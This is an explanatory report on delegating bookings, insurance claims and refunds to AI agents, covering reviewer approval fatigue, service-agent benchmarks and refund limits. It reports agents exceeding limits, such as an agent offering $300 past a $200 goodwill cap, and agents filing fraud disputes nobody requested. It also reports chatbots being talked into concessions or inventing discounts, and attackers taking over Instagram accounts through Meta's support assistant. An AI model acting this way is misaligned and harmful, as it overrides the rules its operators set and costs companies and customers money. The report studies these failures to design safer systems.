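Suppose the employee reviewing the coat refund sees only "Refund $180?" and two buttons. The screen doesn't show whether the coat came back or whether the customer has already had a refund. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of context matters by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny office agents' actions, half of which broke the user's rules.

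| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving reviewers more information helped a lot. Organising it better may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the requests they should have stopped. Trained support staff might do better with the kinds of refunds they handle every day.

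Good review also takes time. 400 approvals take about three hours and 40 minutes at 33 seconds each but less than two hours at 16 seconds each, so a busy employee has a reason to stop reading.

People who face too many prompts may stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking.

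Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

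Anthropic was arguing for that automated check, which is part of its own product. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone spending an employer's money. Still, the decline over a session is a warning for any company that has one person review hundreds of refunds. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude showed them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. A shop's staff may therefore review more carefully if they are asked for fewer approvals, each for a larger decision.

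Over months, reviewers can also get into the habit of approving. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Better code may justify some of the extra approvals, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were looking less closely.

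Reviewers can also end up checking the agent's account of its work instead of the work itself. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time, and several treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. A support employee who reads only the agent's summary of the coat refund is relying on the agent's account in the same way. The approval screen should therefore show the warehouse scan and the payment record, taken directly from the shop's systems.

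Most of this evidence comes from coding and office work, and refund reviewers may behave differently. A shop can test its own reviewers by adding a few fake refund requests that should be rejected to the queue each week and counting how many they reject. If they approve most of them, the approval step gives the shop little protection.

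## How often agents err or are talked into concessions

An agent can wrongly grant a refund in two ways. It may mishandle an honest customer's reasonable request, for example by misreading the return period, or it may apply the rule correctly at first and then give way when the customer argues. Better models should make fewer errors of the first kind, whereas the second kind depends on how the agent responds to a customer who wants it to break the rule. Researchers have measured honest errors in some detail, but there is much less evidence on how often agents give way.

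### How the tests for honest error work

Many published scores for customer-service agents come from *τ-bench* and its successors. Sierra, a company that sells such agents, released the first version in 2024. It has 115 tasks set in a fictional shop and 50 in a fictional airline, each with a database, tools and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. Its instructions, which the agent can't see, describe the customer's identity and goals, and it can't see the agent's tool calls.

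The designers wrote each customer's instructions so that the policy allows exactly one outcome. The agent passes only if the final database matches that outcome and the agent's messages include the required facts. The test is quick to repeat because nobody has to judge whether the conversation went well. But it misses some mistakes. For example, an agent that returns the right item without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still passes.

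An average pass rate doesn't tell a company whether the agent will handle the same request correctly every time. *τ-bench* measures this with **pass^k**, the chance that all k attempts at one task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With four attempts and three successes, there are six possible pairs of attempts, and three of them contain only successes. Pass^2 is then 50%, although 75% of single attempts succeeded.

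The gap widens as k grows. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that eight attempts all succeed is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. So if eight customers make the same request, there is about a one in three chance that at least one gets the wrong result.

Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits code because a programmer can test several drafts and keep one that works, but a shop can't issue a refund several times and keep the best attempt. On *T1-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in several service domains, the best of 12 models scored 61.33% on pass@k and 41.14% on pass^k. It completed roughly a fifth of the tasks in some attempts but not all.

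OpenAI's GPT-4o did best in the original *τ-bench* tests, passing 61.2% of attempts in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%, but would have been only about 2% if every task had been equally hard. The agent must therefore have handled some tasks reliably and failed others most of the time. A company can find the kinds of request that keep failing and send those to staff.

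The designers also examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In just over half, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision. For example, one customer wanted to exchange two items. The agent exchanged the first straight away, despite a warning in the policy that the exchange tool works only once per order, so the customer could no longer exchange the second. In the remaining cases, the agent did only part of what the customer had asked for.

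Another experiment removed the policy from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's score in the shop fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it had mostly been relying on common sense. At the airline, where the rules on baggage and cancellations are more arbitrary, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent's results at a company with ordinary rules may therefore be a poor guide to how it would perform at a company with unusual ones.

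### Scores for newer models

Agents now score higher than they did in 2024. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of single attempts in the shop, airline and telecoms tests. Scores are close to the maximum on the telecoms test, in which the customer also has to carry out some of the steps. The top score in the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, is 99.1%.

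The older airline scores call for some caution because many of the tasks were faulty. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including contradictory policies and wrong answer keys, which can fail an agent that did everything right. Sierra has since corrected tasks in all three domains, and many of the fixes came from an audit by Amazon, according to its announcement of *τ³-Bench*.

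Even when faulty tasks are excluded, agents with similar accuracy can differ in how consistently they reach the same outcome on repeated runs. In Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out those tasks, one agent has an accuracy of 83.1% and a consistency score of 0.77, while another has 80.8% and 0.65.

Scores drop sharply when the agent has to find the policy before applying it. Sierra's newer test, τ-Banking, uses an invented bank with 698 documents covering its products and internal procedures. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. In one example, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The agent has to find both policies, notice that the order of the two requests matters, and later refuse a claim that contradicts the rules.

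When Sierra released the τ-Banking benchmark in March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of single attempts. Giving the model the relevant documents raised its pass rate to only about 40%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the policies. Sierra also found that many models did what the customer asked but also took actions nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute while replacing a card. Such actions can cause more trouble than a refusal because someone has to notice and undo them.

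The top score has since doubled. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists the best model at 51.3%, with two others within a point. Sierra and Artificial Analysis may run the test differently, which could account for part of the rise.

The other large recent test, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), covers more kinds of work. It tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including retail, payments, travel and customer support. The researchers work for Salesforce, which sells AI agents. An earlier benchmark, CRMArena-Pro, mostly graded whether agents found the right information and answered correctly, but *CRM-Agent-Bench* also grades the changes they make to records.

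| Test | Best agent | Single attempts passed | Tasks passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *τ-bench*, shop, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | Under 25% (eight attempts) |
| Telecoms, from Artificial Analysis | JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 | 99.1% | No figure |
| Banking at its release, from Sierra | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (four attempts) |
| Banking some months later, from Sierra | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (four attempts) |
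| Banking, from Artificial Analysis | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | No figure |
| Nine business areas, from Banerjee and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% (three attempts) |

The last row again shows failures clustering in particular tasks. If every task had been equally hard, an agent that passes 85.5% of attempts would have passed only about 63% of tasks three times in a row. The clustering is only partial, though, because some results changed between rounds. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds, but it failed 15 tasks in the third that it had passed in the second, and passed 15 that it had failed. A company that ran the test once and delegated every task the agent passed would therefore have delegated some that the agent sometimes fails.

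Customer support was the hardest of the nine areas. The 16 systems passed 56.35% of the support tasks on average, and the best passed 68%. That system ranked twelfth overall, so a company choosing a support agent by total score could easily pick the wrong one. Banerjee and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting, which may have lowered the scores.

Phone agents do worse than text agents. Sierra tested three voice systems with background noise, accents, interruptions and a poor connection, and they completed 26–38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. Mishearing a name or an email address often made the whole call fail, because the agent then couldn't identify the customer. Voice systems have probably improved since Sierra published these figures in early 2026, but a company shouldn't assume that an agent will do as well by phone as it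 did in a text test.

### Errors a transcript doesn't show

Banerjee and colleagues describe a test run in which an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply to the customer was fine, and it had made all the required tool calls in the right order. The mistake showed up only in the final records, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

For four of the systems, grading only the agent's replies would have counted such cases as successes and overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. A manager who reads an agent's conversations without checking the records could therefore wrongly count about one task in ten as a success. Companies' announcements of how many inquiries their agents "resolve" may be overstated for the same reason, unless they check the outcome as well as the chat.

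Agents can also reach the correct result without following the company's procedure. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow such procedures step by step. The title refers to interactive voice response, the older kind of phone system that asks callers to press 1 for billing. An agent that approves a qualified loan applicant but skips the risk assessment, for instance, has done what the customer wanted but broken the lender's rules.

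The test has 703 simulated conversations in online retail, lending and telecoms. A language model drafted the procedures, and the researchers used only those that five contact-centre workers all approved. A conversation scores zero if even one tool call is missing, extra or misplaced. Otherwise, its score is the share of details the agent entered correctly.

Balaji and colleagues compared two ways of giving the agent its procedure. One put the whole procedure in a single prompt, and the other used code to show the model one step at a time, with only the tools for that step. These are the average scores for GPT-4o, where 1 is perfect.

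| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer leaves out a required detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |

The added structure made almost no difference when everything went smoothly. It helped when a tool failed or information was missing, because the agent with the long prompt tended to continue anyway. A company that tests its agent only on cases without such problems would see little benefit from the extra code and might leave it out.

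Structure also made up for a weaker model. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649 overall when code guided it, while the larger GPT-4o scored 0.564 without guidance. All four models in the test date from 2024, and newer ones may handle a long prompt much better. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which uses the step-by-step design for more than 6,000 customer calls a day, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

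### When the customer pushes

A customer who wants an undeserved refund can keep asking and needs to succeed only once. If an agent correctly refuses 95% of unjustified demands and the attempts are independent, a customer who tries eight times has a 34% chance of getting at least one refund. Software can reduce this risk by counting refusals on an account and passing the customer to a person after the second or third.

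In 2023, the chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website agreed to sell a customer a car for $1. The dealer did not sell it at that price, and the language model behind the chatbot is now several generations old. The exchange was embarrassing whether or not a company is legally required to honour such an offer.

In the second case, the owner of a UK shop said that its chatbot invented a discount code for a customer, and that the discount rose to 80% on an order of about £8,000. If £8,000 was the full price, honouring the discount would have cost the shop about £6,400. This is one person's account of a dispute in which they had money at stake, so the details may be inaccurate. But the failure is plausible, since a chatbot can write something that looks like a discount code without having a discount tool.

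The third incident was more serious because it harmed other people. In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Unlike the dealer or the shop, Meta couldn't fix the problem just by refusing to honour what its assistant had written, because by the time anyone objects, an attacker may already have read the owner's messages or written to their contacts. This incident prompted Patel's advice to verify identity outside the conversation.

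These incidents don't show how often agents err or are talked into concessions, because nobody outside these companies knows how many conversations went normally for each one that made the news. The press also has more reason to report a $1 car than a $20 credit that a customer didn't deserve. Small, unreported concessions could cost companies more in total than the publicized ones.

There is little data on how often agents are talked into concessions. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tested single replies from five widely used models that had no access to tools. How readily the models granted unauthorised concessions varied greatly between service areas, and airline support was the easiest to exploit.

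Banerjee and colleagues provide newer evidence, although it mixes errors made under pressure with ordinary ones. In 165 of their tasks, the agent must not take a certain action, use someone else's details or change a protected record. Across all 16 systems, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. Most failures therefore came from agents that did nothing forbidden but didn't finish the permitted work, so an agent can look safe in a test like this partly because it gets little done.

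The 9% is hard to apply to a real company. It includes forbidden calls that the tool rejected, which would have done no damage. But the test software gave the agent only the tools for one kind of task at a time, which made some forbidden actions impossible, so an agent with every tool might have broken more prohibitions.

Small samples can also hide failures. An agent with a 12% chance of giving in to each forbidden request would refuse all 24 in the *PolicyGuard* tests about once in every 20 runs. To rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, testers would need to see the agent refuse about 3,000 forbidden requests in a row.

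### Whether better models remove the need for limits

As models have improved, there is much less reason for staff to approve each booking or other action with fixed terms. Leading agents now complete most of these tasks, and the mistakes they still make are usually easy to catch and fix.

A better model raises the refund cap but doesn't remove the need for one. With the earlier saving of $5 per case, cutting the agent's extra error rate from 20 percentage points to 2 raises the cap from $25 to $250. If the agent makes no more mistakes than staff do, the rule sets no cap for honest requests. A company would still want one, because a customer who finds a way to get undeserved refunds will ask for as much as the agent can give.

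Limits are most justified where the agent sets the terms. The tests above check whether an agent reaches the correct outcome, but there is no correct amount for a goodwill credit or a negotiated price. An agent could pass every task in the telecoms test and still give a 30% discount to a customer who would have accepted 5%. Better scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a company can let its agent bargain.

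### What laboratory tests miss

The scores could easily overstate how often agents fail in live service. Designers choose difficult tasks because easy ones don't separate good models from bad. Few bank customers have a problem that takes 18 documents to solve, so a model that fails half of the τ-Banking tasks won't necessarily fail half of a bank's calls. In Borovkov and colleagues' live trial, the automated system's work didn't differ significantly in quality from that of human staff.

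The tests also usually count every failed task equally, so forgetting to give a customer their tracking number is treated the same as sending a refund to the wrong card. To set a cap, a company needs to know how much money each error moved, in which direction, and whether anyone got it back, but a pass rate doesn't include this information.

Simulated customers differ from real ones too. In one *τ-bench* conversation, the agent recommended a lamp and the customer accepted it without checking that it had the features they had asked for. Some real customers would have noticed the mistake, and the agent could have corrected it. Balaji and colleagues found that some simulated customers made up information or ended the conversation too early, so some of the failures counted against the agent weren't its fault. Real customers also cause difficulties that the tests may leave out, such as sending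 a photo of the wrong receipt or returning a week later to dispute what the agent told them.

The largest difference between benchmarks and real use is probably that customers learn which requests work, while a benchmark's tasks stay the same however often agents fail them. So an agent's score on launch day is weak evidence of how it will do a month later, and a company needs to keep watching its refund totals after a successful test.

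None of the scores above comes with a figure for human staff on the same tasks, so a company can't use them to work out how much more often the agent errs than staff do. To estimate the difference, it can give the agent and its staff the same sample of past cases and have graders check the results against its records without knowing which came from the agent.

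## Bookings, claims and refunds: what is automated and where it stops

Booking a room, settling an insurance claim and paying a refund each take several steps, and a company can automate some steps while leaving others to people. In a booking, the customer usually confirms the details before the agent commits to them. In a claim, an insurance employee called an adjuster decides what the insurer owes. In a refund, an employee approves large or doubtful payments.

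### Bookings

To book a hotel room, an agent turns the customer's request into a search with a place, dates and number of guests. A tool returns the available rooms and their prices from a database. The customer picks one and confirms the details, and another tool makes the reservation and charges the card. The model doesn't set the price or decide whether a room is available, so it can do little harm at those steps. If the customer later spots a mistake and the rate is refundable, cancelling returns both sides roughly to where they started.

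The weak point in automated booking is the search. In an invented example from *AI Concierge Services*, a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, a traveller asks for an oceanfront hotel in Naples for the weekend. The agent books a non-refundable one in Naples, Florida, but the traveller's flight is to Rome. The example shows why bookings are harder to check than they look. The hotel exists, the room is available and the price is correct, so the booking would pass every check against the hotel's records, but those records don't show which Naples the customer meant. Dates can be ambiguous too, since "next Friday" means different days to different people.

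Only the customer can catch this kind of mistake, so the confirmation has to make it visible. Morgan Lewis suggests that for riskier purchases, especially non-refundable ones, the customer should confirm the destination, dates, number of travellers, total price and cancellation terms before the agent completes the booking. Ordinary code should build that summary from the pending reservation. If the model writes it, it may write "your hotel in Naples" and leave out the state or country that would have alerted the traveller.

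A booking mistake discovered late can cost far more than the room. Suppose the traveller paid $300 for the Florida hotel and now needs a last-minute room in Italy for $900. A company that refunds the $300 and covers the $600 difference loses $900. If the rate had been refundable and the traveller had noticed in time, the mistake would have taken only a few minutes to fix. A company could therefore let its agent book refundable rates after a simple yes, but require the full summary for non-refundable ones.

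Who runs the agent also affects whether anyone can undo the booking. A hotel can waive its own cancellation fee, while a travel site has to ask the hotel or pay the fee itself. The agent may also depend on several outside systems for prices, reservations and payments. Morgan Lewis lists errors that can arise in such a chain, including duplicate reservations, outdated supplier information and unapplied loyalty benefits. Code can prevent some of these errors, for example by refusing a second identical reservation unless the customer has asked for two rooms.

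Group bookings often need a person for a different reason. If a couple wants 30 rooms for their wedding guests, the hotel may decide the rate, the deposit and the deadline for giving back unused rooms case by case, so the agent has no set price to look up.

For standard rooms, companies are automating the whole sequence. HotelPlanner, for example, has announced early access to an AI engine for "end-to-end bookings".

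### The steps of an insurance claim

A claim begins when the customer first reports the loss, a step called the first notice of loss. The insurer then checks coverage: whether the policy was active, whether it covers this kind of loss, and whether the loss is larger than the deductible, the part the customer has to bear. After valuing the loss, the insurer pays the claim or denies some or all of it.

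Travelers has automated the start of the claims process. On 18 February, Travelers (2026) announced an AI Claim Assistant that takes auto damage claims by phone. It also gives callers information about their policy, answers questions and helps them decide whether to file. It then passes them to a digital service where they can upload photos, start an appraisal, schedule repairs and reserve a rental car. Callers can ask for a live specialist at any point. Travelers says the service lets its claim professionals focus on "resolutions", so they appear to still decide what to pay.

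Travelers launched its claims assistant in eight states and expanded it to the whole country within two months, according to OpenAI (2026), which supplies the models. OpenAI calls the assistant "fully autonomous" and advertises a figure of 90% for "customer completion of claims". This means that 85–90% of customers who use the assistant finish *filing* their claim with it, not that AI settles 90% of claims. The figure also comes from a vendor promoting its own product.

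An assistant that gives callers good advice on whether to file a claim saves them and the insurer time, because a driver whose repair will cost less than the deductible gains nothing by claiming. But if the assistant misstates the deductible or underestimates the damage, the driver may give up money the insurer owes. The insurer's records will not show a denial, because the driver never filed. Travelers could look for such mistakes by reviewing a sample of calls that ended without a claim.

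Lemonade, an insurer that has used a claims bot called AI Jim for about a decade, automates much more. According to Lemonade's *2025 Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators, the bot took 96% of first notices of loss without human help as of the end of 2025. Lemonade automated roughly 55% of claims from start to finish. Even at an insurer built around automation, then, about 41 of every 100 claims still need a person after the bot has recorded them.

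| Step | Travelers' assistant | Lemonade's bot |
|---|---|---|
| First notice of loss | Takes auto damage claims by phone | Takes 96% of all first notices |
| Coverage check | Gives policy information and answers questions | Checks the claims it settles |
| Valuation | Hands the customer to a digital service for photos and appraisals | Values the claims it settles |
| Payment | Not among its announced tasks | Pays many simple theft and standard pet claims almost instantly |
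| Denial | Not among its announced tasks | May decline under fixed rules, by the company's 2021 account |

Lemonade pays claims fastest when someone else has already priced the loss, as with a vet's bill or a stolen coat that has a shop price. Claims Journal (2017) reports the insurer's account of a December 2016 claim for a stolen parka worth $979. In three seconds, the bot checked the claim against the policy, ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approved the claim and sent payment instructions to the bank. This was years before today's language models, so paying a simple claim automatically doesn't require one. A flooded kitchen is different because someone has to work out what is damaged and what repairs will cost.

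The bot passes a claim to a person when it lacks the authority to settle it or finds something concerning. It chooses the person by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. Even for theft and pet claims, a person reviews many of them before approval, and Lemonade says some property damage and liability claims take longer.

The share of Lemonade's claims that is automated has grown over the long run but may have levelled off. It was about a third in the filing for the company's stock-market listing, as quoted in Input's *Lemonade swears it totally isn’t using AI for phrenology*. Lemonade's chief claims officer, Sean Burgess, put it at 55% in a March interview with Claims Journal (2025), and it was still 55% at the end of that year. The bot may have run out of easy claims, or the company may just be selling more kinds of insurance with harder ones. The 55% is a share of claims, not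 dollars, and since the bot handles the simplest claims, it probably accounts for a smaller share of the money paid out.

### Who may deny a claim

Lemonade's public statements about automated claim denials seem to conflict. In a blog post answering criticism on Twitter, Lemonade (2021) said it had never let AI reject claims automatically and promised it never would. It said this was because AI is unpredictable and has shown biases against some communities. But in its listing filing, Lemonade described the bot "declining the claim without human intervention", and Input concluded that both statements couldn't be true.

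They can both be true if Lemonade uses "AI" in a narrow sense. During the 2021 dispute, company spokesperson Wissner-Levy said the bot can reject a claim by fixed rules, such as when the customer has no active policy or the loss is smaller than the deductible, according to KTVZ. On this account, AI Jim may issue the refusal, but ordinary code decides it. The distinction is real, but a customer refused by "AI Jim" can't be expected to know which kind of software made the decision.

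Lemonade says in its latest annual report that the bot often pays or declines claims within seconds. That is compatible with the 2021 explanation, but it doesn't establish that every automated refusal still follows fixed rules. Lemonade is an exception to the usual practice of leaving approvals to people, but not a clear example of a language model refusing claims.

Even fixed rules can lead to a wrong refusal. A policy may look inactive because the payment system failed to record a premium. A loss may also look smaller than the deductible, because its value is often a guess when the customer first reports it. A driver with a $500 deductible might estimate $400 for a dented bumper and then learn from the garage that the repair costs $1,500. It would be safer to tell the driver that the claim appears to be below the deductible and leave it open for a repair estimate.

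### Why approving and denying deserve different treatment

Wrongly paying the $979 parka claim would cost the insurer $979, while wrongly denying it would cost the customer that amount and might lead to a dispute. Lemonade warns in its list of business risks that its algorithms may overpay claims, and that failing to pay claims accurately or on time could lead to regulatory action, lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

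Suppose a dispute costs the insurer $5,000 in staff and legal time (an invented figure), and it then has to pay the $979 anyway. Each wrongly denied customer who gives up saves the insurer $979, and each who fights costs it an extra $5,000. So wrongful denials are profitable if fewer than about 16% of those customers fight (979 ÷ 5,979), at least until a regulator or journalist notices. A different dispute cost would change the percentage but not remove the incentive. An insurer that judges its agent only by savings could therefore reward it for refusing valid claims.

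This is a strong reason to let software approve clear claims but not deny doubtful ones, even if no law restricts automated denials. Such an agent pays if the records support the claim and the amount is within its authority, refuses only if a fixed rule settles the matter, and refers everything else to a person. A false alarm then delays a valid claim instead of causing its denial. The wait still has to be short, because two months in a queue is in practice a denial for anyone who needs the money now.

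The argument has limits. There is a maximum that can be wrongly paid on each claim, but it is high for a house fire or a serious injury. Many claims can also arrive together, and OpenAI says a catastrophe can produce more than 100,000 Travelers claims within days. If an automated valuation overpaid each of 100,000 claims by $200, the insurer would lose $20 million before anyone had reviewed the first week's payments.

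### What easy approval costs

An insurer could avoid wrongly denying claims by paying every one, but that would attract people with false claims. One false payout can be much larger than the saving from automating a claim. Lemonade says its cost per pet claim, presumably for handling, fell from $65 to $14. Even if automation accounts for the whole $51 saving, paying one false claim of $510 would cancel the saving on ten honest ones. If quick payment attracted extra false claims at a higher rate than that, the insurer could lose money overall.

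Speed makes this worse because a person who receives money within seconds can try again the same day. The insurer therefore has to check for fraud before it pays. Lemonade asks customers to record a video explaining the claim, and said in 2021 that it uses facial recognition to find people claiming under several identities. Human investigators review the flagged claims. The company estimates that Forensic Graph, its system for finding suspicious patterns in what customers do, has helped it avoid millions of dollars in potential losses. This is hard to verify because nobody can be sure how many of the blocked claims were false.

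Lemonade also tries to make fraud less tempting. Customers choose a cause, and the company aims to donate some money to it each year. It hopes people will be less willing to exaggerate a claim at a charity's expense, but calls this concept untested.

Fraud checks can also lead to wrongful denials. A system that flags more claims catches more false ones but also delays more honest customers. If 2% of claims are false and a check flags 90% of those along with 5% of honest claims, then out of 10,000 claims it flags 180 false ones and 490 honest ones. These rates are invented, but when fraud is rare, most flagged claims are typically honest. A flag is therefore a good reason to have a person review the claim, but a bad reason to refuse it automatically.

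### Refunds, compensation and goodwill

Refunds raise the same problems for smaller sums. People also use the word "refund" for payments that need different rules. A customer whose parcel never arrived is due her money back, while one whose parcel came two days late may be due nothing but still get a $10 credit. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for simulated complaint handling that separate these two kinds of payment and add a third.

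| Payment | What it is for | When the agent may offer it | Most it may offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The price of the product or service | The service wasn't as promised, the product was defective, or the failure was severe | The amount the customer paid |
| Compensation | A loss the failure caused | The company was at fault and the loss was significant | The amount the customer claims |
| Goodwill | An apology | The company was at fault, or the customer was badly affected | $200 per case |

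A refund has a natural ceiling, because customers can't get back more than they paid, and the shop has that figure on file. Compensation depends on what the customer says they lost, such as a missed concert or a ruined suit, so the shop needs evidence from outside its own records. Goodwill has no natural ceiling, so the company has to set one. Under the rules, the agent may promise refunds and compensation only when the record supports them. Otherwise, it may promise only that someone will review the case.

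Ng and colleagues worked out the rules with hospitality and service professionals. They chose $200 to approximate what frontline staff are allowed to give, as a standard figure for comparing industries rather than any particular company's cap. That amount might be reasonable for a hotel but would not be for a burger restaurant.

### Limits over time

With a $50 cap on each refund, ten refunds of $40 all pass, and the customer receives $400 without anyone looking at the account. The tool needs a second limit on the total over a period. If C is the cap per refund, W is the limit per customer over the last 90 days, and S is what the customer has already received in that time, the agent may pay x dollars only if

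**x ≤ C and S + x ≤ W.**

With C at $50 and W at $100, the agent pays the first two $40 refunds and sends the third to a person, because it would bring the total to $120, above W. The period should roll forward each day, because if the total resets on the first of each month, someone can collect $100 on the 31st and another $100 the next morning.

S has to include refunds still being processed. Otherwise, a customer with three chat windows open can ask for $40 in each, and all three will show a total of zero. The tool can prevent this by reserving the amount as soon as the agent requests it and releasing it if the payment fails.

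Some refunds should count less than others toward the limit. If a customer sends back a $40 shirt and the warehouse has scanned it in, the shop has lost little. If the customer says the shirt never arrived, the shop may have lost both the shirt and the money. Counting only goodwill credits and refunds without a return would be much fairer to people who order three sizes and send back two. A shop could also raise the limit for customers who spend more, because four lost parcels are less suspicious in 200 orders than in five.

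A customer can get around the limit by opening new accounts. The shop can look for accounts that share a payment card, a delivery address or a device, much as Lemonade looks for one face under several names. Innocent people share these too, including families and students in the same building, so the shop should send matching requests to a person. If it refuses everyone over the limit outright, it will eventually refuse someone whose parcels really keep getting stolen.

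### What agents do when they don't know the whole story

These limits control how much an agent can pay, but not whether it offers the right kind of payment at the right time. Ng and colleagues tested this in their simulation with 2,500 complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, retailers, and ride-hailing and delivery companies. They started from real complaints that customers had posted to companies' accounts on X, used language models to fill in the background, and edited the results by hand.

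The agent starts with only a summary of the complaint and the company's record of the case. A second language model plays the customer and has a much fuller description of what happened, averaging 291 words. It reveals the details gradually, depending on how the agent responds. The agent is instructed to ask questions when needed and to use the smallest remedy that addresses the problem. The conversation ends when the customer accepts the outcome or gives up.

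GPT-5 then scores each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process, and how fair the outcome was. The table shows average results for all seven models, with the five industries weighted equally.

| Agent's model | Overall score | Customers who accepted | Average goodwill offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.65 | 89% | $41 |
| GPT-5 | 3.58 | 96% | $48 |
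| Qwen3-32B | 3.10 | 89% | $58 |
| GPT-4o | 2.96 | 78% | $44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.75 | 58% | $38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.54 | 76% | $13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.43 | 57% | $39 |

Offering more money didn't reliably win customers over. GPT-4o mini offered three times as much goodwill as Llama, but far fewer of its customers accepted the outcome. The goodwill column leaves out refunds and compensation, so a model with low goodwill offers may have given customers more money in those forms, and the simulation can't show which model was cheapest overall.

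Qwen3-32B offered goodwill in its opening reply in 92% of conversations, GPT-4o mini in 63% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 31%. By then, the customer had revealed only 16–19% of the relevant details. Ng and colleagues conclude that agents use goodwill as an easy way to close a complaint. This is plausible, but the 16–19% figure covers only what the customer had said. An agent could also read the company's record, and an early offer is reasonable if the record already shows that the company was at fault.

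Ng and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent knew the customer's full story from the start. All three scores improved, and the agents engaged more with the actual problem, but they also offered moderately more goodwill. Missing information had therefore made the agents worse at working out what had gone wrong and what the customer wanted, but it hadn't made them too generous overall. Adding a fact-finding step should improve how a company handles complaints but won't necessarily lower its costs.

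In one conversation, an agent running on Qwen3-32B offered a customer the wrong kind of payment. She had paid $399 for an airline lounge membership that she couldn't use on her trip, because the airline hadn't made the restrictions clear, and she asked for a refund. The agent instead offered $50 in goodwill, then $200, then $300, then $200 again. The customer left, saying she would dispute the charge with her card company and complain to the regulator.

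The agent acknowledged that the restrictions had been unclear, so she may well have been due a refund under the rules. It haggled with her over a credit instead of deciding whether she was. Its $300 offer also exceeded the $200 limit, which existed only in its instructions.

Ng and colleagues found that agents often failed to take the initiative with passive customers but could concede too much to very aggressive ones. An agent that does this risks basing payouts on how forcefully customers complain rather than on what went wrong.

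Simple measures reduce some of these weaknesses. Giving GPT-5 a written procedure raised its score from 3.45 to 3.92 and left its goodwill spending almost unchanged. Adding examples of past cases to the procedure lowered the score to 3.58, perhaps because the model had trouble reconciling the examples with the general steps. Ng and colleagues also raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 2.95 to 3.58 by training it on good responses and on comparisons between better and worse ones. Its average goodwill offer fell from $86 to $45, while the share of customers who accepted the outcome rose from 79% to 96%.

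A company could also enforce the order of the steps in code, by blocking the goodwill tool until the agent has recorded what happened, checked whether a refund is due and asked what the customer wants. That would have made the lounge agent check whether a refund was due before it could issue a credit, though the company would still need a second check to catch offers the agent makes in its messages.

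The simulation has no human staff for comparison, and most of the seven models are well behind the current ones. This makes the results better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would happen at a company using a newer model. A company can check its own records for the same problem by counting how often its agent offers a goodwill credit in its first reply, and how many of the customers offered one were due a refund.

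## Why price bargaining is held back, and where it is allowed

A company can't check a negotiated price against a correct amount, because it has no record of what the customer would have been willing to pay. This makes it hard to tell whether an agent is bargaining well or giving money away.

### Two private prices

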